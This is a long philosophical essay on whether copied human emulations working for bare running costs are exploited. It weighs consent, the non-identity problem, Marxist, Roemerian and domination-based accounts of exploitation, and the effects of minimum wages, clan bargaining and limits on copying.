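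Zwolinski objects that it is unfair to demand more from someone who is already doing more than she must. Faraci agrees that it would be bizarre to require people to give a tenth of their income to charity if and only if they give anything at all. But Owner differs from a donor because she and Employee produce something together, and fairness limits how much of it she may keep. She can hire him on fair terms. Outsiders can't make her do that, so in this example they can only leave the job alone or destroy it. So it can be wrong for her to offer the job on unfair terms and also wrong for them to stop her.

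Ferguson objects that a principle of this kind prevents the good it is supposed to promote. Faraci replies that this objection assumes only outcomes matter, when it may also matter that people act fairly. According to Faraci, Ferguson's own solution is a weaker version of the nonworseness claim, in which at least one of the possible mutually beneficial deals is better than no deal. This weaker version is much less useful to the firm. If a bookkeeper's work is worth $100, the possible wages run from just above $10 to just below $100. It could then be better to create her for $60 than not at all, but wrong to create her for $11.

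### Who baked the cake

Kates complains that defenders of sweatshops describe wages as "help", as if they were gifts. If a man bakes a cake alone and offers his neighbour a small slice, she has no right to a bigger one. But if he supplies the oven and ingredients and she does the baking, the cake belongs to both of them, and he can't decide her share by himself. He can't justify giving her a small slice by pointing out that there would have been no cake without him, because that is also true of her.

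A firm that makes an emulated bookkeeper can claim that their positions aren't so equal, because it supplied her as well as the hardware. Kates's principle that people have a claim to what they produce might even seem to support the firm, since it produced her. Susan Moller Okin raised this problem in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), arguing that if people owned whatever they made, mothers would own their children. The sensible conclusion is that making a person gives nobody a claim to her or her work. The firm can still ask to be paid for the hardware she keeps using.

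Kates says a worker's share should be proportional to her contribution, but he doesn't say how large it should be. With 10,000 workers, average output is $20 each, and running costs take $10 of that. If a worker and the owners of the land and machinery had equal claims to the rest, her pay would be $15. If her contribution is what the last worker adds, nothing is left to divide after running costs. His argument defeats the idea that her wage is a gift, but by itself it doesn't show that $10 is too little.

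He also replies to the suggestion that workers can waive their claims. A worker who does so makes it harder for others to hold out for fair pay, especially when there are more workers than jobs. In the numerical example, if 2,500 people are working for $20, one more copy lowers everybody else's wage by 0.4 cents. Together the others lose about $10, the same amount the newcomer has left after paying her running cost. So adding her does make others worse off. The firm could still argue that nobody else is *wronged*, since sellers don't normally have a right to yesterday's price, but it would have to defend that moral claim.

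### If she really consents

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, defends some unfair deals by appealing to consent rather than by comparing them to no deal. He assumes unfair terms are wrong unless something cancels the wrong, and argues that valid consent does. His example is an old smartwatch, worth about $75 on eBay, that he considered selling to his neighbour for $20 but ended up giving to her. If people may give away their property or labour, he argues, they may also sell it for an unfairly low price. We even accept adults' consent to purchases that leave them worse off, such as cigarettes and lottery tickets.

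A man who sells his neighbour a watch cheaply wants her to gain, whereas an underpaid worker would gladly take more. Ferguson replies that whether the buyer acts wrongly would then depend on the seller's private attitudes, which the buyer may have no way of knowing. That is a fair point about the watch, but an employer who pays his bookkeeper $10 can be fairly sure the bookkeeper would prefer $15.

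Ferguson holds that unfair pay wrongs a worker only if her consent is undermined by fraud, coercion or the kind of pressure that makes people decide badly. He judges threats by the moral baseline, so an employer who is free to walk away from a negotiation doesn't coerce anyone by saying he will. Ferguson concludes that many standard cases of exploitation, including some sweatshop jobs, aren't wrong. He makes an exception for people in such danger that others are obliged to help them.

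The firm can't use this argument to justify creating a bookkeeper, because she doesn't yet exist to consent. She may later be glad that she exists, but that isn't the same as agreeing to a wage. Once she is running she can agree to one, and whether her agreement is valid depends on what the firm is allowed to do if she refuses. If the firm owes it to her to keep her running but threatens to stop, her consent is invalid even by Ferguson's standard, and the low pay wrongs her.

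The maker's duty to support the bookkeeper also affects whether she can waive her claim to fair pay. Faraci compares an underpaid worker with a lender who is owed $100 and settles for $50 because he can't get the rest. The borrower still owes him $50. The comparison is open to question as a criticism of ordinary employers, who owed the worker nothing before they hired her. It works better against a maker who already owes the bookkeeper support and offers her a job instead.

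### The slave child

The arguments so far would apply to anyone who takes a badly paid job. The firm's special claim is that this worker would otherwise never have lived.

In "The Paradox of Future Individuals" (1982), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who don't plan to have children. A slaveholder offers them $50,000 for a child who will be his slave. They want to buy a yacht, so they agree. Suppose the child's life is worth living even though he is a slave. Without the contract he would never have been conceived, so the parents haven't made him worse off. They still seem to have done something terrible.

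Parfit called the general difficulty the non-identity problem. In *Reasons and Persons* he describes a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby now and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so waiting would not have been better for the one she has. Yet she still seems to have had a strong reason to wait, and the problem is to explain that reason without pointing to anyone who is worse off because of her choice.

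The non-identity problem helps makers of emulations less than one might expect. A child conceived a year later would be a different person, but a copy started from the same file on the same machine at the same moment would surely be the same person whether she was paid $10 or $15. If the firm could have afforded $15, she can compare her life with a better one that she herself could have had. A rich firm may say that it *wouldn't* have made her at that wage, but that would have been its own choice rather than a constraint it faced. The non-identity problem matters more when nobody could have made her on better terms, as when a firm that rents all its machinery can barely cover a $10 wage.

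Even then, the slave child case suggests that a life can be worth living and still be wrong to create. Kavka explained this by saying that the child's life is restricted, meaning it seriously lacks something that generally makes human life valuable. He also extended Kant's rule against using people merely as means to forbid using their creation that way. Creating a bookkeeper only for profit, keeping her on a locked server and deleting her when business is slow would fail both tests. Creating one who earns $10 but holds her own file and can change jobs might pass them. She wouldn't be a slave, though her poverty would count against creating her.

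Parfit approached the question by comparing outcomes. If the same number of people will live either way, he thought, it is worse if those who live are worse off. A firm that will make 100 copies in any case therefore has a reason to make the 100 who will have better lives. This principle doesn't cover a choice between 100 comfortable workers and 10,000 poor ones. Adding up everyone's welfare can favour the larger group, even one whose lives are barely worth living, if it is large enough. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and never found a theory that satisfied him, so the firm can't treat the matter as settled in its favour.

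### What a creator takes on

Critics of the nonworseness claim sometimes point out that parents have duties to their children even though nobody has to have children. According to Kates, defenders of sweatshops can accept this but deny that it applies to employers, who aren't parents. A firm that creates its own workers can't so easily make this reply, especially since it chose to start them without savings.

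Seana Shiffrin's "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999) explains why creators might owe something even to people who are glad to be alive. In her example, a rich man wants to share his fortune with islanders who are already comfortable. He can reach them only by air, so he drops gold bars from a plane, and one bar breaks a man's arm. The gold is worth $5 million, and the injured man may be pleased on the whole. Shiffrin thinks the donor still owes him an apology and compensation. It can be right to break someone's arm to pull him out of a fire, because that spares him something worse, but the gold didn't save the islander from any greater harm.

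A person who doesn't exist is in no trouble, so creating her doesn't rescue her. It gives her a life and imposes the burdens that come with it. A copied bookkeeper, for example, wakes up remembering a husband who now lives with somebody else, and she has to earn her running cost from the first day. On Shiffrin's view, she can value her life and still hold her maker responsible for those burdens.

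One objection is that this makes every parent liable for having children. Shiffrin largely accepts that, and regards having children as morally riskier than people suppose. Nobody asked her islander about the gold, whereas the bookkeeper's original was willing to be copied. This helps the firm, because the original's willingness is some evidence of what the copy will accept. But it weakens the copy's complaint about being made more than her complaint about what happens if she changes her mind.

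It is hard to demand something in return for a benefit that a person never requested. This applies even to existence, which the firm might say outweighs any burden and makes low pay a reasonable return. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines neighbours who set up a public-address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. A man who has enjoyed listening doesn't owe them a day of his own, because he never agreed to the scheme. The bookkeeper never agreed to be made, either. She owes nothing if the firm made her as a gift, and a trade would have needed her agreement beforehand, which was impossible to get.

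Timing also undermines the idea that she waived her rights in exchange for being created. Powell and Zwolinski have in mind a worker who gives up a claim because the employer won't hire her otherwise. That worker already exists and can decide whether the job is worth it. The bookkeeper could give up her claims only after waking up, when her existence no longer depended on it. Even Nozick, who was wary of unchosen obligations, thought that a person who exists has claims against people who created him in order to violate those claims.

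Thin margins are therefore a weaker excuse for firms that create their own workers. Snyder's Debbie, who would go bankrupt if she paid more, has a good excuse when she hires someone whom other people made. Her excuse would be much weaker if she had made the worker herself, knowing that she couldn't support the worker, because she could have avoided the duty by not creating anyone. The duty might still require no more than a notice period and a right for the worker to her own file, so it doesn't obviously follow that a creator must pay the worker $15 for as long as she stays.

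### Two decisions, and who loses by each

The firm's argument treats two decisions as one. The firm first decides whether to create a bookkeeper, and if it doesn't, nobody misses out. Later it decides whether to employ her and on what terms. By then she exists, and may stop running if the firm turns her away. Being free not to create her doesn't entitle the firm to treat her however it likes as long as her life is worth living. If it did, parents could take everything their grown children earned above the bare minimum, because they could have chosen not to have children.

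Keeping the decisions apart also affects what the law should do. Zwolinski and Powell oppose higher legal standards for sweatshops mainly because they expect some workers to lose their jobs. Richard thinks most of the available evidence supports that expectation, though others dispute the economics. Coakley and Kates (2013), in *The ethical and economic case for sweatshop regulation*, argue that it is unregulated sweatshops that harm workers. Both sides are arguing about people who already exist, but a rule about emulations might affect only people who don't:

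| What happens | Effect on workers who exist | Effect on possible workers |
|---|---|---|
| A sweatshop closes because its costs have risen | They lose jobs they preferred to their other options | None |
| A new minimum wage makes a firm dismiss bookkeepers who are already running | They may be unable to pay for their own running | Fewer are made |
| A minimum wage applies only to copies made from next year | They keep their jobs and face fewer new competitors | Fewer are made |
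| A firm makes a new copy although an unemployed bookkeeper wants the job | She stays unemployed | One more is made |

Someone who opposes closing sweatshops can consistently support a rule that stops firms from creating workers they won't pay properly. The economist Joan Robinson remarked that being exploited by capitalists is a small misery compared with not being exploited at all, which may be true of a woman whose factory has closed. But if a copy is never made, nobody exists to be miserable. Faraci's reason for not interfering with Owner was that Employee would suffer if Owner withdrew the job. Outsiders have no comparable reason to hold back before a copy exists.

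Such a rule still has drawbacks. Originals who wanted to be copied would lose their fees, and customers would pay more. Some people also think it is good in itself to add happy lives to the world, and they would see a rule that prevented thousands of such lives as a great loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson disagreed in 1973, arguing that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. The question is still disputed, but even if Narveson is wrong and the loss is a reason to want more people, none of the missing people could complain about it.

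A firm with a vacancy should therefore usually hire an existing worker before creating a new one. Kates discusses Berkey's argument about an employer who must choose between hiring a very poor applicant at an unfair wage and a well-off one at a fair wage. Berkey suggests that hiring the poor applicant may be better, and Kates allows that her need could outweigh the unfairness. The choice between an unemployed bookkeeper at $10 and a new copy at $15 is easier, because the bookkeeper may stop running without the job, while the copy loses nothing if the firm never makes her. The bookkeeper still has a claim to the extra $5 that the firm was ready to pay the copy.

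A firm could try to avoid dealing with existing workers by creating a new bookkeeper each morning and deleting her each night, so that every wage was part of a decision about whether to create someone. This wouldn't work for long, because each bookkeeper could ask for better terms once she existed. The firm would also have to delete a great many workers after a single day to avoid the claims of one who had been running for years.

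## Whether ownership of the hardware makes the arrangement exploitative

If 10,000 emulated workers earn $10 each in an economy with a yearly income of $200,000, the other half goes to the owners of the land, machinery and energy supply. If 100 humans own these in equal shares and do no work, each gets $1,000 a year, a hundred times what a worker earns. Some of these owners may never have hired anyone, and every wage may be the competitive one, so an objection to their income has to be an objection to how ownership is distributed.

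The $10 running cost includes no profit, so the companies that rent out computers don't get rich. The $100,000 goes to people who own things that workers need and that nobody can copy cheaply. "The hardware" therefore has to include power stations and other machinery as well as the computers that emulations run on.

### Six hours for herself, six for the owners

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that a wage worker's day is divided between work for herself and work for her employer, much as a medieval serf spent some days on his own land and others on his lord's. The serf could see whom he was working for, but the wage worker is paid for every hour, so all her work seems to be for herself.

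What she sells is her capacity to work, which Marx called labour-power. He thought that its value, like that of any other commodity, depends on the labour needed to produce it, and producing it means keeping her alive and fit to work. Her wage therefore tends to equal the cost of her subsistence. But she can produce more in a day than it takes to keep her for a day, and her employer keeps the difference, which Marx called surplus value. The rate of exploitation compares surplus value, S, with wages, V:

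rate of exploitation = S / V

In one of Marx's examples, a capitalist spends £410 on materials and machinery wear, and £90 on wages, then sells the product for £590. The £410 is only carried over into the price, so the new value is £180. The workers get £90 of this and the capitalist keeps £90, so the rate of exploitation is 100 per cent. His profit on the whole £500 is only 18 per cent, and Marx thought this figure made the exploitation look much milder than it was.

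If the $200,000 in the emulation economy is what remains after paying for materials, the rate there is also 100 per cent, since the owners' $100,000 is divided by the $100,000 spent on computing. In a twelve-hour day, a bookkeeper works six hours to pay for her computing and six for the owners.

This rate is a poor measure of how well workers live. Because wages are always half of output in the example, the rate is the same for the first 100 workers, who have $90 a year to spare, as for the 10,000 who have nothing to spare. If wages were 80 per cent of output, the rate would be only 25 per cent, even if each worker still earned $10.

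Marx's idea of subsistence also covers more than survival. It includes training, raising children to replace the workers who die, and the comforts that free workers in a particular country have come to expect, which he called a "historical and moral element". He thought that workers paid just the physical minimum could keep going only "in a crippled state". That needn't be true of an emulation, because a firm can restart her from a copy saved when she was rested. She may still remember evenings off and consider them part of a normal life. But if other clans never wanted evenings off, competition could lower her wage until it no longer covered them, without making her any worse at her job.

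### What the workers make

Beyond this arithmetic, Marx's theory also assumes that labour is the only source of new value, an idea most economists abandoned after the 1870s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several reasons, including that skilled and unskilled hours have no common measure and that land has a price although nobody made it. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff also showed that the same mathematics works if another commodity takes the place of labour, so a "corn theory of value" would be just as legitimate. Ten thousand identical bookkeepers would make labour easier to measure in standard units, but that doesn't answer the other objections.

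Cohen (1979) argued in *The Labour Theory of Value and the Concept of Exploitation* that Marxists don't need the labour theory of value to accuse capitalists of exploitation, and that the theory even contradicts the popular claim that labour creates value. According to the theory, a thing's value depends on how much labour it would take to make another one *now*. Suppose someone bottles clean air while it is free and plentiful, and people later have to manufacture it. The bottled air then has value although no labour went into making it, so its value can't come from past labour.

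Cohen replaced that claim with a plainer one: workers create the *product*, and the product has value. His argument then runs as follows:

1. The worker is the only person who creates the product.
2. The capitalist receives some of the product's value.
3. So the worker receives less than the value of what she creates, and the capitalist receives some of it.
4. So the capitalist exploits the worker.

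An owner can object that his property contributes as much as the workers do. Output would fall from $200,000 to about $141,000 if half the land, machinery and energy supply disappeared, and by the same amount if half the workers left. Cohen answers that making production possible isn't the same as producing, just as someone who lends a knife makes cutting possible but doesn't do the cutting.

That is true, but it doesn't settle how much the lender may charge for the knife. The argument needs a further premise about when it is unjust to take something from a person without giving her anything in return. Cohen said he had left this premise vague, and that he was identifying the real basis of the Marxist accusation without showing that it was sound.

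An emulation's employer might also deny that she made anything, because his computer did the computing. If emulations are persons, this is no better than saying that a human accountant's neurons did her work and she didn't. The employer has a more serious reply if the law treats her file as his property, since he can then say that he can't steal labour she doesn't own. Rodgers, in *Exploitation as Theft*, quotes Cohen's remark that a thief can take from someone only what properly belongs to her, so anyone who accuses capitalists of stealing from workers must believe that workers own their labour-power. Cohen found this belief troubling because, if people fully own their labour and whatever it produces, taxing them to support children or the infirm also looks like theft. An emulated worker's defenders can avoid the problem by claiming only that nobody *else* owns her or her labour, although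 that doesn't entitle her to everything she makes.

### Forced to sell labour for computing

Marx called the wage worker "free in the double sense" because he is free to sell his labour-power and has nothing else to sell. A shoemaker without leather cannot make boots, and he still has to eat, so he must sell his labour to someone who has leather.

A person without wages might beg for food or grow it. An emulation needs computing instead, which she can't get in either way, and she may stop running as soon as her account is empty. But stopping may be less final than starving if she can trust someone to store her file and restart it when she has a job.

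A human worker needs food to live and separate tools to work, such as a tailor's sewing machine. An emulated bookkeeper could use the same computer to stay alive and to do the accounts, so if she owned it, she could sell finished accounts to customers instead of selling her labour to an employer. At the prices used earlier, the computer would cost her $20 and last four years.

This would free her from any particular boss, but it wouldn't raise her income if her trade also depends on land, machinery and an energy supply that others own. If all 10,000 workers became self-employed and rented those things at the market rate, they would pay the owners $100,000 and keep $100,000. Nobody would be selling labour-power, but everyone would have the same income as before, so the owners' income doesn't depend on the employment contract.

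Some Marxists would say this leaves out the most important part, force. The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman calls a society exploitative when it systematically forces unpaid labour out of one class for the benefit of another. Will Kymlicka objects that someone can be exploited without being forced to work. If the government ran every emulation free of charge, an emulated bookkeeper might take a job for spending money, and her employer could still keep an unfair part of what she made. Force isn't sufficient either, because a government forces taxpayers to support people too ill to work, and few people call that exploitation.

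### Leaving with an equal share

In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?*, the economist John Roemer proposed that Marxists define exploitation by the effects of an unjust distribution of productive assets, instead of as an unequal exchange of labour.

Roemer imagines workers leaving the economy with an equal share per person of all productive assets that can change hands. On his test, owners exploit workers if the workers would gain by this and the owners would lose. He added that the owners must also dominate the workers, and that the owners would have to be worse off if the workers left with only what they already have.

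The example has 10,100 people, so an equal share of the $100,000 is about $9.90. Adding the $10 wage gives each worker about $19.90. Each worker would have the same amount, to the nearest cent, if the workers took 99 per cent of the assets and set up their own economy.

| Arrangement | Income of each worker | Income of each owner |
|---|---|---|
| Present economy | $10 | $1,000 |
| Workers leave with an equal share of the assets | $19.90 | $19.90, if the owners work |
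| Workers leave with nothing but their files | $0 | $200, if the owners work |

The figures for owners assume that they work as productively as emulations. If the owners don't work at all, they get nothing. They lose in both cases, so if they also dominate the workers, they exploit them.

The last row corresponds to what Roemer calls feudal exploitation. A serf would be better off leaving with just the land and labour he already had, because he would no longer have to work for his lord. The workers in the table wouldn't gain by leaving with only their files, so owners don't exploit them in the feudal sense. But a bookkeeper whose employer locks up her file and pays her $10 a year, when other firms would pay $100, is much more like the serf, because she would gain $90 a year just by leaving with her file.

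Jon Elster objects to Roemer with an example of two groups that own equal property and never trade. One group works hard for religious reasons, but only because its members enjoy seeing lazy people they believe are damned. The other group works little because the puritans' way of life repels them. If the idlers left with their share of the assets, they would be better off and the puritans worse off, so without its condition about domination, Roemer's test would imply that the puritans exploit the idlers. Kymlicka complains that this condition is ad hoc, because Roemer's concern with who owns the assets doesn't explain why domination should matter. Roemer admitted that he had no clear account of it.

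The objection is weaker here because the emulated workers and the owners trade with each other, and the owners' income comes from what the workers produce. *What Is Exploitation?* (Roemer 1989) replies to Reiman's broader complaint that Roemer had defamed Marx's concept by reducing it to a question of distribution. Reiman has a point, since an equal distribution wouldn't stop one worker from locking up another.

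### When every new copy can claim a share

Roemer's test assumes a fixed number of people, but people who can copy themselves can change that number within hours. Suppose the workers win their equal share, and every new copy is entitled to one too. Copying then continues, as it does when a law shares out all output equally, until there are about 40,000 workers. Each has a $5 wage and a $5 share, which together just cover her running cost.

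The $9.90 gain and the rich owners are gone. By Roemer's test, nobody exploits anybody in this economy, yet its workers are exactly as poor as the 10,000 were, so the test doesn't measure poverty.

Leaving with an equal share would have nearly doubled the income of the 10,000 until the new copies arrived. An owner might argue that they therefore weren't being exploited, since leaving would have done them no good in the end. But they would have lost the gain because of the rule that lets anyone create a new claim on the assets without giving up any of her own. Equal ownership can stop owners from living off workers, but it can't keep workers' income above running cost unless a new copy's share comes from somewhere other than the shared assets.

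A copy's share could come out of its original's, as children split an inheritance. Suppose that is the rule, and only one worker wants to copy herself until her clan is living on $10 a head. Her clan would grow to about 140 members and then stop. The other workers' wages would fall by about 7 cents, but their shares would rise by about the same amount, because more workers make land and machinery more valuable. They would still have $19.90 each, and only the clan that chose to multiply would be poorer.

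The 140 copies might think this unfair. Each owns almost nothing and would gain nearly $10 a year by leaving with an equal share, so if domination is set aside, Roemer's test now implies that the other *workers* exploit them. The copies didn't choose to be poor, since their original made that choice for them. But their neighbours have only kept their own shares, so the copies seem to have a better complaint against their original than against their neighbours.

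Copying also makes it unclear whether owners need their workers. Owners who keep saved files can replace 10,000 workers who leave with 10,000 new copies the next morning. They would still depend on workers in general, since the new copies are workers too, but they would lose nothing by parting with the present ones. A literal reading of the test would therefore wrongly clear them of exploitation. The files also don't fit Roemer's distinction between property that can change hands and talents that can't, because a scan is a talent that someone could sell. Dividing the scans equally along with the other assets would give each bookkeeper a small stake in everyone else's mind, so the test has to exclude them.

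### An injustice in the past

Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation requires an earlier injustice. On his view, an employer exploits a worker if that injustice causes him to gain more from their deal, and her to gain less, than they otherwise would have. If a worker earns $2 an hour because someone unjustly took away her other options, her employer exploits her. He doesn't exploit her if she earns $2 only because many other people can do the job and nobody has wronged any of them, even if she is very poor and he could pay much more.

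On Steiner's view, a $10 wage isn't exploitative if the emulation's original agreed to the copying, the emulation's lender was honest and the owners acquired their property justly. Critics of the wage would have to find an earlier wrong that led to it.

The hardware may have been seized from a clan of copies that once owned it. Suppose 100 copies of one bookkeeper together owned 1 per cent of the land and machinery, which brought them $1,000 a year. Each copy had $20 a year, $10 from the holding and $10 in wages. A government then decided that software can't own property, confiscated the holding and sold it to a human investor. Each copy now has only its $10 wage, and the investor collects the $1,000 a year that the clan lost. This is exploitation by Steiner's definition.

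A law that merely stopped emulations from owning savings could do as much harm. When the wage was $100 a year, a worker could have saved $90 of it. At 5 per cent interest, she would have had $200 before the end of the third year, and the interest on that would pay her running costs indefinitely. If the law let her employer keep that money, the law is why she still needs a job now that the wage is $10.

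Unauthorised scans are harder to assess. Suppose 2,500 workers who were copied with permission earn $20 each, and thieves then add 7,500 copies made from stolen scans. The wage falls to $10 and the owners' income doubles to $100,000. On Steiner's view, the owners now exploit the 2,500, even if they knew nothing about the theft. But the stolen copies wouldn't exist without the theft, so they can't say they would have earned more without it. Steiner's comparison therefore works better for the 2,500 than for the stolen copies. One could repair it by asking what a stolen copy would have if the thieves had respected her rights once she was running, which might include her freedom and some compensation.

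The legal scholar Steven Walt, whom Ferguson quotes, objected that most property was acquired dishonestly at some point, so Steiner's view makes almost every unequal exchange exploitative. Human owners would bring such property into an economy of emulations, including land that somebody once took by force. Steiner can answer that an old wrong counts only if it affected the terms of the present deal. That answer helps with the confiscated 1 per cent, but nobody can say what a bookkeeper would earn if no one had ever stolen land.

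Zwolinski argues that a past injustice is neither sufficient nor necessary for exploitation. If an arsonist burns down someone's house, a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild it profits from a crime without exploiting the owner. Likewise, a host that charged an escaped stolen copy the usual $10 would not be exploiting her. Zwolinski also imagines a man stranded in the desert through his own bad planning, whose rescuer demands everything he owns. Similarly, if an emulation forgot to pay for her hosting and had an hour left, a rival host that asked for her life savings would seem to be exploiting her, even though nobody had wronged her before.

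Defenders of Steiner's approach could reply that refusing to help someone in danger except at a ruinous price is itself unjust. That seems plausible, but then the injustice is the host's present demand. Past wrongs explain why some people are vulnerable and who owes them compensation, but they don't seem necessary for exploitation.

### Owners who can pause, copy or read their workers

Nicholas Vrousalis defines exploitation as enriching oneself by dominating someone else. For him, a powerful person dominates another when he gets her to treat his power over her as a reason for doing what he wants. This is narrower than the usual meaning of domination, which is being subject to another person's power to interfere at will, whether or not he uses it.

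An owner who controls the computer on which an emulated bookkeeper runs has many opportunities to take advantage of her. If he can pause her whenever he likes, he may never need to mention that power to benefit from it. Suppose she remembers that he once paused a colleague for a month. She stays late when he asks, and he bills a client for the extra hours.

If the hardware owner can copy an emulated worker, she can't pressure him by refusing to work. He can pause her and run a copy he saved before she thought of refusing.

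If the hardware's owner can read an emulated worker's file well enough to learn the lowest wage she would accept, he can offer her a cent more. When her work is worth $100 and she would accept $11, he keeps almost $89. An owner who can't read the file this way could learn her lowest wage by making different offers to a hundred copies of her.

Vrousalis supports his view with the case of a man who finds a woman in a pit. He could easily get her out, but will only do it if she pays him a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. Most people think he exploits her, and they don't ask whether it was her fault that she fell in. Vrousalis takes fairness to mean equality adjusted for what people are responsible for, so he concludes that exploitation needn't be unfair.

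Ferguson changes the case so that the rescuer asks only a fair price but has the same power over the woman. It is then hard to see any exploitation, which suggests that the unfair price was the problem. The philosopher Richard Arneson similarly argues that people can use each other's weaknesses to their own advantage without dividing the benefits unfairly or doing anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who profits from a woman's hunger by selling her a sandwich. It is hard to see anything wrong with that unless the price is unfair.

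This objection succeeds against the claim that exploitation can be fair. An owner who could pause a bookkeeper at any moment, but who paid her the full value of her work and charged her only her running cost, would dominate her in the usual sense without exploiting her. He would resemble the fair rescuer. She would still want him to lose the power to pause her, because he might sell the company.

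Giving her control of her own file would end that domination, but it might not raise her pay. If other firms will take her, she would also no longer meet Robert Goodin's conditions for exploitable dependence (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Those conditions, like Joan McGregor's account of coercion in markets, require the weaker party to depend on a *particular* stronger party.

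In a competitive economy, power and profit may also belong to different people. The host can pause the worker but makes no profit. Her employer gives her orders but spends everything he earns on wages and rent. The owners of the land and machinery get $100,000 a year and may not know that she exists. None of the three clearly fits Vrousalis's definition, because the owners who profit don't give her orders.

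Some philosophers therefore describe exploitation as structural, arising from the way an economy is organised. Gabriel Wollner says a structure is exploitative when it puts people in positions where they must take unfair advantage of others to earn as much as they can. Some later versions of Roemer's approach don't require identifying who exploits whom. A person counts as exploited if she does more work than went into the goods she consumes, and as an exploiter if she does less. The average worker here produces $20 a year, so $10 of computing represents half a year's labour. Each bookkeeper works a year and gets back half a year's labour, while each owner does no work and can consume fifty years' worth.

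The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against saying that the system itself exploits anyone, because a system can make people vulnerable without gaining anything from it. The gains go to people, who may hold shares in several companies. If one investor owns the host, the employer and the power station, he both profits from the bookkeeper's work and has the power to pause the bookkeeper, even though the three businesses are separate.

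## Bargaining arrangements and whether they would change the verdict

An emulated bookkeeper on $10 a year might be helped by a law that raises her wage, a clan that makes fewer copies of itself, or enough savings to turn the job down. These would address different complaints. A higher wage would make her pay fairer, but her host could still pause her. Savings would let her refuse a job but wouldn't change what it pays.

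### A legal minimum wage

Suppose a law sets the minimum wage at $20 a year. Firms hire only as long as one more worker adds at least that much to output, so they stop at 2,500 workers instead of 10,000, and output falls from $200,000 to $100,000:

| Minimum wage | Workers | Output | Running costs | Left to all workers together | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
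| $15 | 4,444 | $133,333 | $44,444 | $22,222 | $66,667 |
| $20 | 2,500 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| $25 | 1,600 | $80,000 | $16,000 | $24,000 | $40,000 |

Output halves, a loss of $100,000, but $75,000 of that used to pay for the computing of 7,500 people who no longer have jobs. The amount left after running costs therefore falls by $25,000, from $100,000 to $75,000. The owners lose $50,000 and the workers gain $25,000.

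The law is far worse for those 7,500 if they are already running than if nobody has made them yet.

The law would also have to define "year". Running costs rise in proportion to speed, so an employer could run 5,000 bookkeepers at double speed, pay each of them $20 per calendar year and get as much work as 10,000 did before. Each would spend the whole $20 on computing. The minimum therefore has to apply to the hours a worker experiences. An employer who also hosts the workers could still get round the minimum by charging them $20 for computing that costs $10, much as some mining companies recovered wages through the company shop.

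A job that leaves $10 to spare also encourages copying. If copying is free and jobs change hands often, an original can gain by making more copies as long as their average pay, in and out of work, covers their running cost. That continues until 5,000 people are taking turns at 2,500 jobs and averaging $10 each, which leaves no gain. A minimum wage therefore needs some limit on copying, or at least a rule against making a copy unless there is a vacancy for her.

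Hanson warned io9 that the further a minimum wage rises above the market wage, the more eagerly business people would evade it with hidden copies of themselves, and that stopping them might take draconian enforcement. This differs from his warning that wage floors invite enslavement, because the hidden copies would be willing participants and would not report the evasion to the police.

At $20, a bookkeeper gets more than the $15 used earlier as a decent minimum. She can also save $200 in about 14 years and then live on the interest. Until then, the minimum wage doesn't change what happens to her if she refuses to work, so an employer who would delete her for refusing is still threatening her.

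### A clan that limits its own copying

A clan might get the same result without a law. In 1994 Hanson suggested that some families of copies would centralise decisions about copying, so that no member could make more copies by herself, in order to control their prices. If one clan did all the work, it would choose the number of copies, L, that leaves it the most after running costs:

clan's surplus = L × (1,000/√L − 10)

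The clan's total surplus is largest at 2,500 copies, when the wage is $20 and the surplus is $25,000. Beyond that, another copy lowers the others' total pay by more than she earns above her running cost. A clan that cared about each member's income instead of the total would stop much sooner, since with 100 copies each would have $90 left after running costs.

But a second clan of equal skill would undercut the first until both worked for $10. Pay might fall less if each clan had to decide how many copies to train before seeing what its rivals did. In the standard economic model of that situation, the wage would be $13.33 with two clans, $10.53 with ten and about half a cent above $10 with a thousand.

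Even under the harshest competition, a clan that is better at a job than any other can charge for the difference and earn more than its running costs. In *Boost For Being Best*, Hanson estimated that if employers could choose from ten billion humans, the best at a given task would be slightly over 3 per cent more productive than the second best. That advantage is worth about 20 minutes of extra leisure in a ten-hour working day, or about 30 cents a year on top of $10, enough to save $200 in roughly 72 years. If the top two clans agreed not to undercut each other but still had to beat the third, they could take about 30 and 10 extra minutes respectively. He considers these underestimates. If the gaps between emulations' incomes were like those between the world's five richest people, the best worker could take about an hour of extra leisure.

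A commenter objected that nobody knows whether a clan would spend its surplus on its members' leisure, and Hanson agreed that this isn't obvious. Members might have little say in the matter. The clan has to control them closely because one deserter could ruin the arrangement by offering to work for $12 and letting her employer copy her without limit. Hanson argues that clans which fail to hold together on wages will disappear because they can't recover the cost of training. By this argument the surviving clans would be disciplined, but their discipline could be harsh. If a clan keeps its members' files and refuses to restart anyone who undercuts it, a copy depends on her relatives to keep running, as she would otherwise depend on her employer.

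The original's promise doesn't bind a new copy to her clan, just as it doesn't bind her to a firm, so the clan can't rely on it either. The clan could fairly let each copy choose, once she is awake, whether to stay on its terms or leave with her file but no share of its savings. No clan can strike effectively while the employer has saved files of its members.

### Permits, taxes and bonds

Bostrom and Shulman argue that a universal safety net, such as a basic income, would require limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". Suppose a government collects $50,000 a year from the owners and pays $10 to each running emulated person. It can support 5,000 people. Human children take months to produce and years to raise, but someone could make another thousand copies in an afternoon. Since the payment would cover the copies' whole running cost, their maker wouldn't need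 to have work for them.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an equal payment to humans and digital minds would have to fall towards what a digital mind needs, which is far below what keeps a human alive. They test a limit on copying by asking whether we would accept the same limit on ourselves. They think most societies would restrict reproduction if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, because a few people who made children they couldn't support would soon bankrupt the welfare system. This test seems fair because it doesn't assume that emulations matter less than other people. A limit on copying may also be easier to accept than a limit on children, because someone refused her thousandth copy loses less than a couple refused their first child.

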